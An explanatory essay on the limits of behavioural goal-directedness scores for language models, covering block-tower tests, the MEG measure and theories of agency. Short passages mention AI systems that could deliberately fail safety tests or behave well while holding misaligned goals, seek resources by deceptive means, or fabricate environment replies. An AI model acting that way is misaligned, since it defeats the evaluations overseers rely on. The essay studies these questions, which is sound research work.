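# Limits of behavioural scores as evidence about agency in language models

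## What behavioural scores of goal-directedness measure and what is inferred from them

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour towards bringing about some outcome. Researchers have recently begun to measure it in language models, mostly with behavioural scores, which they compute from what a model does in a set of tests, without examining its internals. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) expect more goal-directed models to make more autonomous agents, and suggest that developers could train models towards a higher score or monitor the score for safety. But such a score supports some conclusions well and others hardly at all, and words like "motivated" and "agentic" make it easy to confuse the two.

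In one of that study's tests, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a simulated world of toy blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can learn a block's height only by requesting a measurement, which has a random error of typically a tenth of the true height. The researchers tell the model that measurements may be noisy, that taking several will give a better estimate, and that it may take any number of them.

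Suppose a model measures each block once, stacks the two with the highest measurements, and ends up with a poor tower. One measurement is a weak basis for the choice because a 9 cm block will measure lower than an 8 cm block about one time in five. Averaging four measurements of each reduces the chance of that mistake to about one in twenty. The poor tower has several possible explanations. The model may be unable to deal with noise, or it may be able to but not have made the effort. It may have put a quick answer ahead of a tall tower. A differently worded request might also have led it to measure each block ten times.

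Something close to this happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, in a related task where the aim is to build two towers of roughly equal height. It measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but it took no more and built a suboptimal tower. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so at least those three were wrong. Yet in a run of the tallest-tower task, the same model remeasured the two leading blocks until it had four readings of each, and built the best tower available. Reading only one of these transcripts would give quite a different picture of the model from reading only the other. Newer models may well measure more carefully than those Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025, but successful results need just as much interpretation as failures.

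### From producing text to taking actions

The designer of a thermostat or a chess program gives it its goal, so nobody has to search for one. The case of a language model is less clear. Given a prompt, which is text from a user or developer, the model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software uses these likelihoods to pick a piece, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The same model will write a eulogy for one prompt and repair a spreadsheet for the next. It is not obvious that any of this amounts to having a goal, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not be best understood as agents.

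The question becomes more pressing when a developer runs the model in a loop. The model writes a reply containing a command in a fixed format, a program carries out the command and returns the result as new text, and the model replies again. In the block test, the command might be to measure a certain block, and the result would be a reading in centimetres. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid maze and had it move towards a goal square one step at a time. When the loop includes real tools, such as a web browser or a command line, the model's replies have effects outside the conversation.

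The software that supplies a model with tools, memory and repeated calls is called a scaffold, or harness. It can do very little, as in the block test (Everitt and colleagues describe their models as non-scaffolded), or a lot, for instance by splitting a large goal into smaller ones and giving them to the model in turn. Testers also choose the prompt, any worked examples, how to sample replies and how much effort to allow the model. Together these choices are called the elicitation, and they can affect results. For example, a line in the prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" somewhat improved its towers. A score therefore describes a model under particular test conditions: one elicitation, one scaffold and one range of situations.

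### What the numbers stand for

A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a model in a loop, the policy gives the probability of each next command given the transcript so far. Testers see only samples from the policy. Arghal and colleagues ran their model ten times on each grid. One of the simplest behavioural scores they measured was the share of its steps that a perfect navigator could also have taken from the same square.

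The score measures behaviour relative to a specific goal, which researchers often write as a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The paper's score is how much better one can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it is after the cheese than by guessing at random.

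Suppose a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis allows for imperfect mice, so its best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and note that a change of sign would fix it.

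Everitt and colleagues base their score on capability, which is what a system can do when it makes full use of its abilities. The share of perfect steps and the mouse's 0.19 don't take direct account of this. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a propensity "to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so a model that is bad at measuring can get full marks for a mediocre tower if it does its best, while a skilled model loses marks if it doesn't use its full ability. "Goal-directedness" can therefore mean agreement with the best route, predictability from a utility function, or use of ability, and there is no reason to expect a model to do equally well on all three.

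### Five claims that a score may support

Suppose that over many runs a model measures carefully, builds the tallest tower or one nearly as tall, and earns a high score. A reader might take the score as support for any of the following claims.

1. In these tests, the model's behaviour served the assigned goal.
2. The model used the abilities it has.
3. The model pursued this goal, and not another that fits its behaviour equally well.
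4. The goal belongs to the model, and not only to its prompt and scaffold.
5. The goal will guide the model in conditions that nobody has tested.

The first claim is close to a summary of the data. It needs a baseline, such as the height of a tower made from two blocks picked at random, and enough runs to rule out luck. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. If a model reliably builds taller towers than the random baseline, its behaviour served the goal, whatever the explanation.

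For the second claim, a tester also has to know what the model could have done. A careless model will sometimes pick the right blocks and build a tall tower, while a model making its full effort may still build a low one. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. They let their model see the whole grid partly for this reason. When language models could see only part of it, even leading ones performed poorly and kept retracing their steps, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked capability or goal-directedness.

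The third claim is hard to establish because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that builds the tallest tower may be directed at tall towers, at doing whatever the prompt asks, or at producing the sort of transcript that earned approval in training. In the block test, all of these goals call for the same moves. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the problem with a mouse that may be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Repeating the same test does not help, because the goals can be distinguished only where they call for different actions.

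The fourth claim depends on where a goal comes from. The tower is an assigned goal, which the model receives in its prompt or task. Without the sentence about towers, the model has no reason to build one. An intrinsic goal comes from training and carries over from one prompt to another. Everitt and colleagues state that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They also mention that other goals might interfere. For example, developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

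The same study found that models ranked in roughly the same order across its tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. If they are right, the property is something like diligence, a readiness to work towards whatever goal the model is given. This trait is stable across tasks, but it is not an intrinsic goal, and it doesn't show whether the model has any.

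The fifth claim goes beyond the test conditions, to tasks with other tools, higher stakes or no apparent observer. One difficulty is that results from a narrow set of tasks may not generalise. All the towers are built in one simulated world, with at most five blocks in the main tasks, and Everitt and colleagues would ideally like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before calling their measure robust. A second difficulty is specific to systems that might have goals. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals, meaning goals at odds with what its developers intended, could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals.

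The claims are listed in order of how much they require beyond the data, starting with the least, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, a model could have a lasting goal of its own but pursue it with little effort, which would make the fourth claim true and the second false.

The first two claims are enough for many purposes. For example, a firm can learn from a good score that a model will do careful work on tasks much like the tested ones. Attributions of agency and forecasts of risk usually depend on the last three claims. Agency is the capacity to act on goals. MacDermott and colleagues cite what philosophers call the standard theory, which holds that an agent is something capable of intentional action, meaning action explained by mental states such as goals. To explain an action by a goal, we need to know which goal it was. To attribute that goal to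 the model, we also need to know that it was not merely supplied by the prompt.

Forecasts of risk work in a similar way. Many of them start from the observation that resources, influence and freedom from interference are useful for almost any long-term goal, so that a system which pursues such a goal hard enough may seek them by deceptive or harmful means. Everitt and colleagues accordingly call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for systems that use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term end. Getting from a block score to a forecast of that sort takes a view about what the model is after, whether it would still be after it under another prompt, and how it would act once it had real influence to gain. (An assigned goal can do harm too, if somebody assigns a bad one or the model pursues a harmless one recklessly. A forecast of that harm has to cover the prompt and the scaffold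 along with the model.)

### Two views of what having a goal is

How much evidence the third and fourth claims need depends partly on what it is to have a goal, which philosophers disagree about. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy called the intentional stance. To predict what something will do, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. The strategy works on people, most animals and a chess computer, which will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. It also works in a degenerate way on a thermostat. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that it will stay there. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires consists entirely in being reliably predictable by this strategy. He accepts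 the name "interpretationism" for this position with some reluctance, because he thinks it is an objective fact whether the strategy succeeds. He also accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes predict a person's behaviour about equally well, with no further fact to determine which set the person has.

The rival view is that a goal must be an internal cause of what the agent does. Its best-known source is the 1963 essay that opens Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argues that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, say, or a sense of duty) and believes that this action is of that kind. This pair of attitudes explains the action only if it caused it. For example, a driver nearing a turn may have a reason to signal but raise his arm only to stretch. His reason fits the movement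 just as well as if he were signalling, but he raises his arm in order to signal only if that reason causes him to raise it. The chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with making this causal view the dominant one in the philosophy of action. He was writing about people, but Rajcic and Søgaard see attempts to find goals in a model's internal states as closer to this tradition than to Dennett's. In the blocks example, the causal view allows that two models could produce identical transcripts even though only one builds tall towers because of an internal state that works as the goal of building them.

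## Separating the pursuit of a goal from the ability to reach it

On either view of what a goal is, a poor result is weak evidence that a system lacks one. The result depends on both the system's ability and how much of that ability it uses, and a tester who sees only the result can't separate the two. For example, the maze agent that Arghal and colleagues tested became less accurate on harder grids, but so would a determined navigator with limited skill.

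People cope with this problem fairly well when they watch each other. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants watched animations of an agent that had to collect one of three coloured gems in a maze with locked doors. In one, the agent uses a key on the first door to the red gem without first collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew that the agent would never reach it. A standard computer model of goal inference, which allows for slips in single moves but not for bad plans, shifted towards the yellow gem because the agent could still reach that one without a key. In the computer model that best matched the participants' judgements overall, agents plan only a few steps ahead.

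Even a failure can reveal a goal if the observer knows what mistakes to expect. We know from a lifetime of experience what mistakes people tend to make, but we have to test a language model to find its limits.

### A score that allows for ability

Some tendencies are easy to separate from ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a system prefers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. No option takes more skill to choose than another, so the answer reflects the system's attitude to risk. Diligence is harder to isolate because it shows only in tasks that also take skill. Asking models how motivated they are doesn't solve this problem. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' answers to this question correlated with a language model judge's ratings of the quality and effort in their work, but a model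 may report more motivation for tasks it is good at.

Everitt and colleagues instead measure ability separately and judge the model against what that ability should allow. They fault earlier measures, including that of MacDermott and colleagues, for equating goal-directedness with performance. Their tasks give every outcome a number, the return, which in the tallest-tower task is the height of the tower. The score is

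GD = (actual return − random return) / (predicted return − random return)

The actual return is the model's average result, and the random return is what random choices would achieve. The predicted return is an estimate of what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 would show that the testers had underestimated its abilities.

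Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this approach could in theory handle some awkward cases, such as a stone in place of the mouse in the maze. The stone can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do, and a measure that ignores ability may not show whether the stone is pursuing the cheese. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the stone's predicted return equals its random return, so the score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That result is sensible for a stone, but it points to a practical difficulty with weak models. The closer the predicted return is to the random one, the more a small error in either changes the score.

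### How subtasks predict full effort

Testers can't observe full effort directly, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. They then simulate how a model would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as the real model did in those separate tests.

The tallest-tower task has one kind of subtask, estimating a block's height. The researchers let the model measure a single block any number of times before it answers, and they record the error in its answer. A computer then takes the true block heights from one of the model's tower runs, adds one of the recorded errors to each, and picks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights.

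Suppose the blocks are 9.2, 8.6, 8.1, 6.4 and 5.3 cm high, and the errors drawn are +0.1, −0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and 0. The estimates are then 9.3, 8.1, 8.4, 6.2 and 5.3 cm. The simulated model stacks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 17.3 cm, 0.5 cm shorter than the tallest possible. The computer also stacks two blocks at random for the baseline. It repeats the whole process 10,000 times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and averages the results to get the predicted and random returns. Because the blocks come from the model's own runs, drawing taller blocks by chance raises all three quantities in the formula.

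The other three tasks involve dividing all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. Three blocks can be divided into two towers in 3 ways, four blocks in 7 and five blocks in 15.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
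| Cognitive Effort | Name the best division into two towers, given the heights | Listing divisions, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and Execute | Find the best division and build it, given the heights | The Cognitive Effort subtasks, and building a specified division |
| Combined Task | Find the best division and build it, using noisy measurements | All five subtasks |

The simulation for Cognitive Effort has more steps. It randomly generates as many divisions of the blocks as the model listed when the testers kept asking for another. It then adds an error to the height of each division's shorter tower, matching the size of the errors the model makes when it calculates such heights, and picks the division that looks best. Finally, it moves as many blocks to the wrong tower as the model did when it had to pick the best division from a list. For tasks that include building, it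 also reproduces the model's building mistakes.

These simulations are approximate. In the procedure Everitt and colleagues describe, for example, the computer draws each height error without regard to the block's height, although measurement noise grows with height. The errors for tall blocks, which matter most for the tallest tower, are therefore somewhat too small, and the predicted return is probably slightly too high.

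### Results from eight models

Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task 90 times per model, 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involve measuring, but the gap was too small for Everitt and colleagues to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The choice of larger task made little difference.

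The results for Plan and Execute show how the formula's scores differ from a plain record of performance. In the building tasks, the environment had a 20% chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20% chance of inserting an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. No model did the full task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as accurately in the full task as in the subtask. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly flawless when they only had to build but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they got lower scores.

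Everitt and colleagues also tried to change effort directly through the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance in the tallest-tower task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter, so why bother, reduced its performance, especially with five blocks. Neither instruction gave advice on method, so the improvement suggests that the model had some unused ability. But the encouraged model still fell far short of the predicted return, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the rest of the gap was also unused ability. The result is also hard to reconcile with the main finding for the same model and task, where the gap was too small to be certain of. Everitt and colleagues report this experiment for only one model.

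### How much depends on the prediction

The score depends on the predicted return, as a hypothetical case with five blocks shows. Block heights are drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 cm, so two blocks picked at random average 15.0 cm together, while the tallest two of five average 17.5 cm. If a model's towers average 16.8 cm and the simulation predicts 17.3 cm, the score is (16.8 − 15.0) / (17.3 − 15.0) = 0.78. If the simulation predicted 17.5 cm instead, the same towers would score 0.72.

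| Predicted return | How the model did in the subtask | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 cm | It estimated heights without error | 0.72 |
| 17.3 cm | It made small errors | 0.78 |
| 16.9 cm | It made large errors | 0.95 |
| 16.8 cm | It did no better than in the full task | 1.00 |

If the prediction changes by 6 mm, a model that seemed to use less than three quarters of its ability can seem to use nearly all of it. With three blocks, the score is about twice as sensitive to such changes, because the best tower is on average only 1.25 cm taller than a random one.

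The model in the last row may do badly in the subtask because it can't do better, in which case the perfect score is correct. But it would get the same score if it fell short of its ability to the same degree in the subtask and the full task. The formula treats performance in the subtasks as the model's ability, so it can detect a shortfall only if the shortfall is smaller in the subtasks than in the full task.

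### Doing the parts but not the whole

Everitt and colleagues say their method assumes, among other things, that the model identifies how the subtasks combine to solve the whole task. If it doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning. They read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right plan, such as measuring the blocks before comparing ways to stack them.

In the three tasks with two towers, however, all the models needed a nudge to understand reliably that their first guess at a division might not be the best. Without the nudge, some would presumably have stopped at that guess and scored lower. The formula would then have counted their misunderstanding as a lack of goal-directedness, even though a few words could clear it up.

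Models may also score low because they do worse when the transcript gets long. To check this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, having them estimate each block in turn and then build. The models generally did better this way than when they faced the whole task at once, although the transcript was at least as long. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse with long transcripts in the Combined Task with four or more blocks.

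This is good evidence that length is not the main cause, at least for the larger Gemini models. But taking a model through the subtasks also gives it a plan, because the testers decide that every block needs a proper estimate before any building starts. Both a model that had been slacking and one that was bad at making or keeping to such a plan would therefore improve.

Other research suggests that combining steps is a separate ability from solving each one. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often models fail a problem even though they can solve every step in it. This failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It also fell, but not to zero, in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it fell from 49% to 18%.

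Models may also fail these problems through lack of effort. That explanation is less plausible for one result in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models on mathematics problems and their intermediate steps. For every model tested, in 33–48% of the problem groups, the model could solve the steps but still failed the whole problem when given both an outline of the solution and the answers to the steps, which left little work to do.

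*STaD* (2026) likewise finds that tests of isolated skills systematically overestimate how well a model will use those skills together. It compares two small models that scored nearly the same, 19.2 and 18.2, on a test of reasoning about dates and times. One, a Llama model, tended to need more help with individual skills, while the other, a Granite model from IBM, had trouble combining several. In Everitt and colleagues' formula, the Llama model's weakness would lower the predicted return, but the Granite model's would look like a lack of goal-directedness.

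These causes can be hard to tell apart, as a sample run of Plan and Execute shows. The model had three blocks of 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm and correctly worked out that the tallest should stand alone. It then put the tallest block on the 8.17 cm one, which left the 5.10 cm block as the lower tower. After one of the random Wikipedia passages, it wrote that the passage had nothing to do with its block-stacking task and declared the task complete. The model was clearly able to find the right division, but it may have lost track of its plan or not bothered to check the result. The transcript fits both explanations.

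If a model is bad at combining subtasks, the prediction is too high, which makes the score too low. In the five-block example, suppose the best the model could do in the full task was 17.0 cm rather than the predicted 17.3 cm. Its true score would then be 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.90, but the formula gives 0.78.

### Effort in the subtasks

The method also assumes that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than large tasks. Everitt and colleagues find this intuitively plausible and argue that their results support it. They say that if it were false, either the models would all have scored 1 or transcript length would have explained the difference, and neither was the case.

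If we set aside trouble with combining steps, a score below 1 indicates that the model tried harder in the subtask than in the full task, but it doesn't show that the model made its full effort in the subtask. In the published transcripts of height estimation, models stop after three to five measurements, even though measuring carries no penalty and the instructions set no limit. With noise of 10%, the average of five measurements has a typical error of about 4.5%, and ten more would reduce that to 2.6%, so a model that stops at five may well be able to do better.

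When a model performs below its ability on the subtasks, the prediction is too low and the score too high. Trouble with combining steps has the opposite effect. If the model in the example could estimate heights without error, its true score would be 0.72. Since either error may be present, a reader can't treat the reported 0.78 as an upper or a lower limit.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might even find the larger task more motivating, or use the extra time to correct mistakes, and they adjusted their prompts and test format to reduce such effects. A more direct test would use the encouraging and discouraging prompts on both the subtasks and the full tasks. If the subtasks require little motivation, the prompts should have little effect on them. In two published sample runs of height estimation, Gemini 2.0 Flash took five measurements with either prompt, which fits the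 assumption, but two runs are far too few to show whether it is true.

### Choosing the right breakdown

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may look fully goal-directed when testers divide a task one way but not when they divide it another way. Several of the models they tested got full marks on Cognitive Effort but not on other tasks. They add that the most informative tasks are those a model can solve only by using all its capabilities.

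Height estimation is an imperfect match for the tallest-tower task. The subtask requires one accurate height, whereas building the tower only requires knowing which two blocks are tallest, so measuring an obviously short block five times would be wasteful. When Gemini 1.5 Pro built the best tower by remeasuring only the two leading blocks, it averaged 2.5 measurements per block. That was a sensible approach, even though the model might measure a single block more times in the subtask.

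Fewer measurements per block need not mean less effort. A model that measures one block five times in the subtask, and each of five blocks twice in the full task, goes from five measurements to ten. Everitt and colleagues reply that a reduction might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. The reply is fair, and it means the case for slack depends on the towers the models built, not on the number of measurements they took.

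The same mismatch affects the prediction. The predicted return is defined as the best that any policy with the same abilities could achieve, but the simulation gives every block an error typical of the subtask, as if the model took equal care with each one. A model that concentrated on the tallest blocks could beat this prediction and score above 1.

Many tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter, have no natural breakdown into parts. For these, Everitt and colleagues assume that goal-directedness is a property of the model, so that a score from tasks that divide into parts gives some evidence about how goal-directed the model is on the others.

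### Unfinished runs and repeated measurements

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs in which the model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Smaller models occasionally failed to finish, and larger ones rarely did. A measure of goal-directedness should cover models that drift off task or never start building. Suppose that 3 of 30 runs in the five-block example didn't finish, and that the tester counted each of them as a random tower of 15.0 cm. The model's average would drop from 16.8 to 16.62 cm, and its score from 0.78 to 0.70. The rule could also penalise diligence, because it would exclude a model that followed its instructions by measuring for 100 steps.

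A more important omission for today's models is that the published scores don't cover reasoning mode, which developers now mostly use for long tasks. Everitt and colleagues experimented with reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic evaluation difficult. The models may have been confused about the format or taking a shortcut.

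Repetition causes the opposite problem, because it can look like persistence. Everitt and colleagues treat the number of measurements in the height-estimation subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness. This measure resembles tests of how long people keep going as each further step brings less benefit. But language models, especially weak ones, sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. Everitt and colleagues concede that the test can't distinguish habit from deliberate behaviour. To limit the effect of loops, they report the median number of measurements, which follows the ranking of the models much more closely than the mean does.

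Loops may have affected other results. The finding that models measure less within larger tasks is based on comparing mean numbers of measurements. If a weak model sometimes loops in the subtask, its mean there will be inflated and the drop will be exaggerated. Extra measurements may also improve the model's estimates, whatever the reason for them, which would raise the predicted return and lower the model's score.

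More recent work confirms that repeated measurement is a poor sign of diligence. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had five language models run a simulated laboratory search limited to 60 noisy measurements. At each step a model could test a new candidate or retest an old one, and at the end it had to name the best. On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements for retests, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%. A simple scripted strategy that retested 24% of the time found better candidates than any of the five models.

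The three models kept retesting half the time or more even when Karim and Keon removed the noise, so they can't have been doing it mainly for accuracy. Giving them a summary of past measurements made little difference, but a list of untried candidates reduced retesting in all three. Karim and Keon conclude that the models retested because they were short of new candidates worth trying. An observer could easily have mistaken this retesting for thoroughness. Gemini 3.1 Pro retested too little, only 14% of the time, and often chose its winner on a single measurement, as some of the older models did with their blocks.

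Karim and Keon's design also suggests a way to tell the causes apart, because each kind of help they gave would work only if a particular explanation was right. In the block tasks, a tester could compare an encouraging line with a line of advice, such as "measure each block five times". If the advice helped much more than the encouragement, poor planning would be the more likely explanation.

### What consistency across tasks adds

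Everitt and colleagues' main defence is that the results agree with each other, especially in how they rank the models, which is similar on all four tasks. Such agreement can't be assumed, because small changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour. If the scores were mostly noise, the ranking would change from task to task.

Errors in the predictions could also produce a consistent order. Height estimation contributes to two of the four predictions, and the three subtasks about dividing blocks contribute to three. If the tests overestimate a model's ability at one of these subtasks, its score will be too low on every task that uses that subtask. A lasting weakness at combining steps would also lower a model's score on all four tasks. Consistency is therefore evidence of some stable difference between models, but not necessarily a difference in how far they use their abilities.

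The falling-tower test is more useful here because it doesn't involve subtasks or predictions. The model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls over partway through. The model is told that strong winds were to blame and that it can stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 wrote that the wind might make the job impossible and stopped after its tower fell at 5 blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, and the model wrote that it was determined to complete the task and stacked all 15.

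The models' ranking by average height in this test matches their ranking on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. This exception is substantial because three of the eight models were Gemini models, including two of the three that Everitt and colleagues name as coming closest to full goal-directedness. Ability also confounds this test. A model may stop because it gives up too easily or because it reasonably predicts that the next tower would fall too, and that prediction depends partly on its ability.

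The tests agree with each other, so these models probably differed in something stable that affects how much of their measured skill reaches the final result. It is less clear whether this should be called "motivation". The best evidence for unused ability is the effect of the encouraging prompt, and runs like the one in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more measurements and then took none. Both show a model doing less than it could or less than it said it should, but neither shows how much of the gap in scores this explains.

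### Newer models

All eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same score for later models or for any model run in a reasoning mode. The best models of early 2025 already scored close to 1 on these tasks, so stronger models might well all score near 1, and distinguishing them would require harder tasks.

The nearest later work, *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, uses a different method. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen model services, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. They scored how well each model carried out seven operations, such as planning, choosing the next action and recovering from errors. They also collected each model's scores on seven abilities from ordinary benchmarks, and used these to predict its operation scores with a statistical model fitted to the services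 of all the other providers. They call the difference between the observed and predicted scores a capability realization gap.

The gaps were large. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the older GPT-5.5 on five of the seven benchmark abilities, including reasoning and the use of knowledge, but did worse on six of the seven operations. It scored 39.7 out of 100 for choosing actions, compared with 54.1 for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than predicted, while the Claude models tended to score higher than predicted. The gaps stayed consistent when Guo and colleagues compared different subsets of the tasks.

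This is evidence from current models that similar benchmark results can go with quite different conduct in longer tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also supports this, finding that measures of capability predict performance better when combined with measures of tendencies. But a capability realization gap is even further from measuring effort than Everitt and colleagues' score is. It compares a model's performance with what is usual for models with similar benchmark results, so if all of them slacked to the same degree, the gaps would not show it. A model may also fall below its predicted performance because it lacks a skill that the seven benchmarks don't test, such as keeping track of a bank's rules over a long conversation.

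## Why the same behaviour fits many different goals

Even if testers could measure exactly how much of its ability a model uses, they would not know what goal it was working towards. Everitt and colleagues don't have to identify the goal, because they choose it themselves and score the model on the height of the tower it builds. To conclude that the model's goal was to build a tall tower, a tester would have to rule out other goals that lead to the same moves.

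MacDermott and colleagues compare goals more directly. They score a system on how well a given goal predicts its behaviour, and in one version they search for the goal that predicts it best. A high score is good evidence that the behaviour isn't random, but much weaker evidence that the system has that goal. This is partly because of how the score works and partly because of problems common to every inference from behaviour to goals.

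### How a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on Dennett's intentional stance. To apply it to a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, they need to know what moves to expect from a mouse that is trying to get cheese.

If we predict that the mouse always heads for the cheese, we give every other move a probability of zero, and a single lapse makes the average log-probability minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every degree of success the mouse could have. For each one, they predict the most random behaviour that achieves it, so they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. The best of these predictions determines the score.

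For a single choice, the predicted probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × utility), where β is a number that stands for the mouse's rationality. With a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, this gives

P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

At β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows its behaviour gets closer to optimal. The real mouse has an average utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The prediction has the same average when β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. This value also fits the real mouse's behaviour better than any other β.

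| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average log-probability of the mouse's moves | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.47 | 0.95 | −0.64 | 0.05 |
| infinite | 1.00 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The mouse's MEG is the largest advantage, 0.19. The prediction with infinite β is perfect for a mouse that always heads for the cheese, so that mouse has the maximum MEG of 0.69.

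In a longer task, the calculation works backwards from the last move, so each move's prediction accounts for the utility that later moves can bring. It then adds up the advantages of all the moves. A mouse that faced the same choice ten times and headed for the cheese 80% of the time would score 1.93, almost three times as much as a perfect mouse with one choice. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Comparing scores from tasks of different lengths would be misleading, because a longer task provides more opportunity for evidence.

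When the goal is unknown, the tester can pick a set of target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score for any utility function over them. In the mouse example, only three options matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent.

### What a high score leaves open

MEG gives the same score to a mouse that always runs from the cheese as to one that always takes it. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all the utilities by some number, or adding a constant, should leave the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it does, even when the multiplier is negative, which turns a preference for cheese into an aversion.

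The choice of target variables causes more problems. Suppose a language model always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and the tester treats the text of the reply as the target. A utility function that assigns 1 to that text and 0 to every other text predicts the model perfectly, whether the reply is a proof or gibberish. The same is true of any deterministic policy, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how far a language model is directed at its own text would not be very insightful. The score may also be misleadingly low if testers leave out the variable the system is directed at.

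MEG also tends to score means higher than ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through the food it gets, then the MEG score for food, taken over all utility functions, is at least as high as the score for hunger. They call means of this sort pseudo-terminal goals. To prove the theorem, they take any utility function over hunger and give each food the average utility that follows from eating it. The resulting function over foods gives every policy the same expected utility as the original, so it makes the same predictions. The best utility function over foods therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour at least as well as the best one over hunger, and may predict it better.

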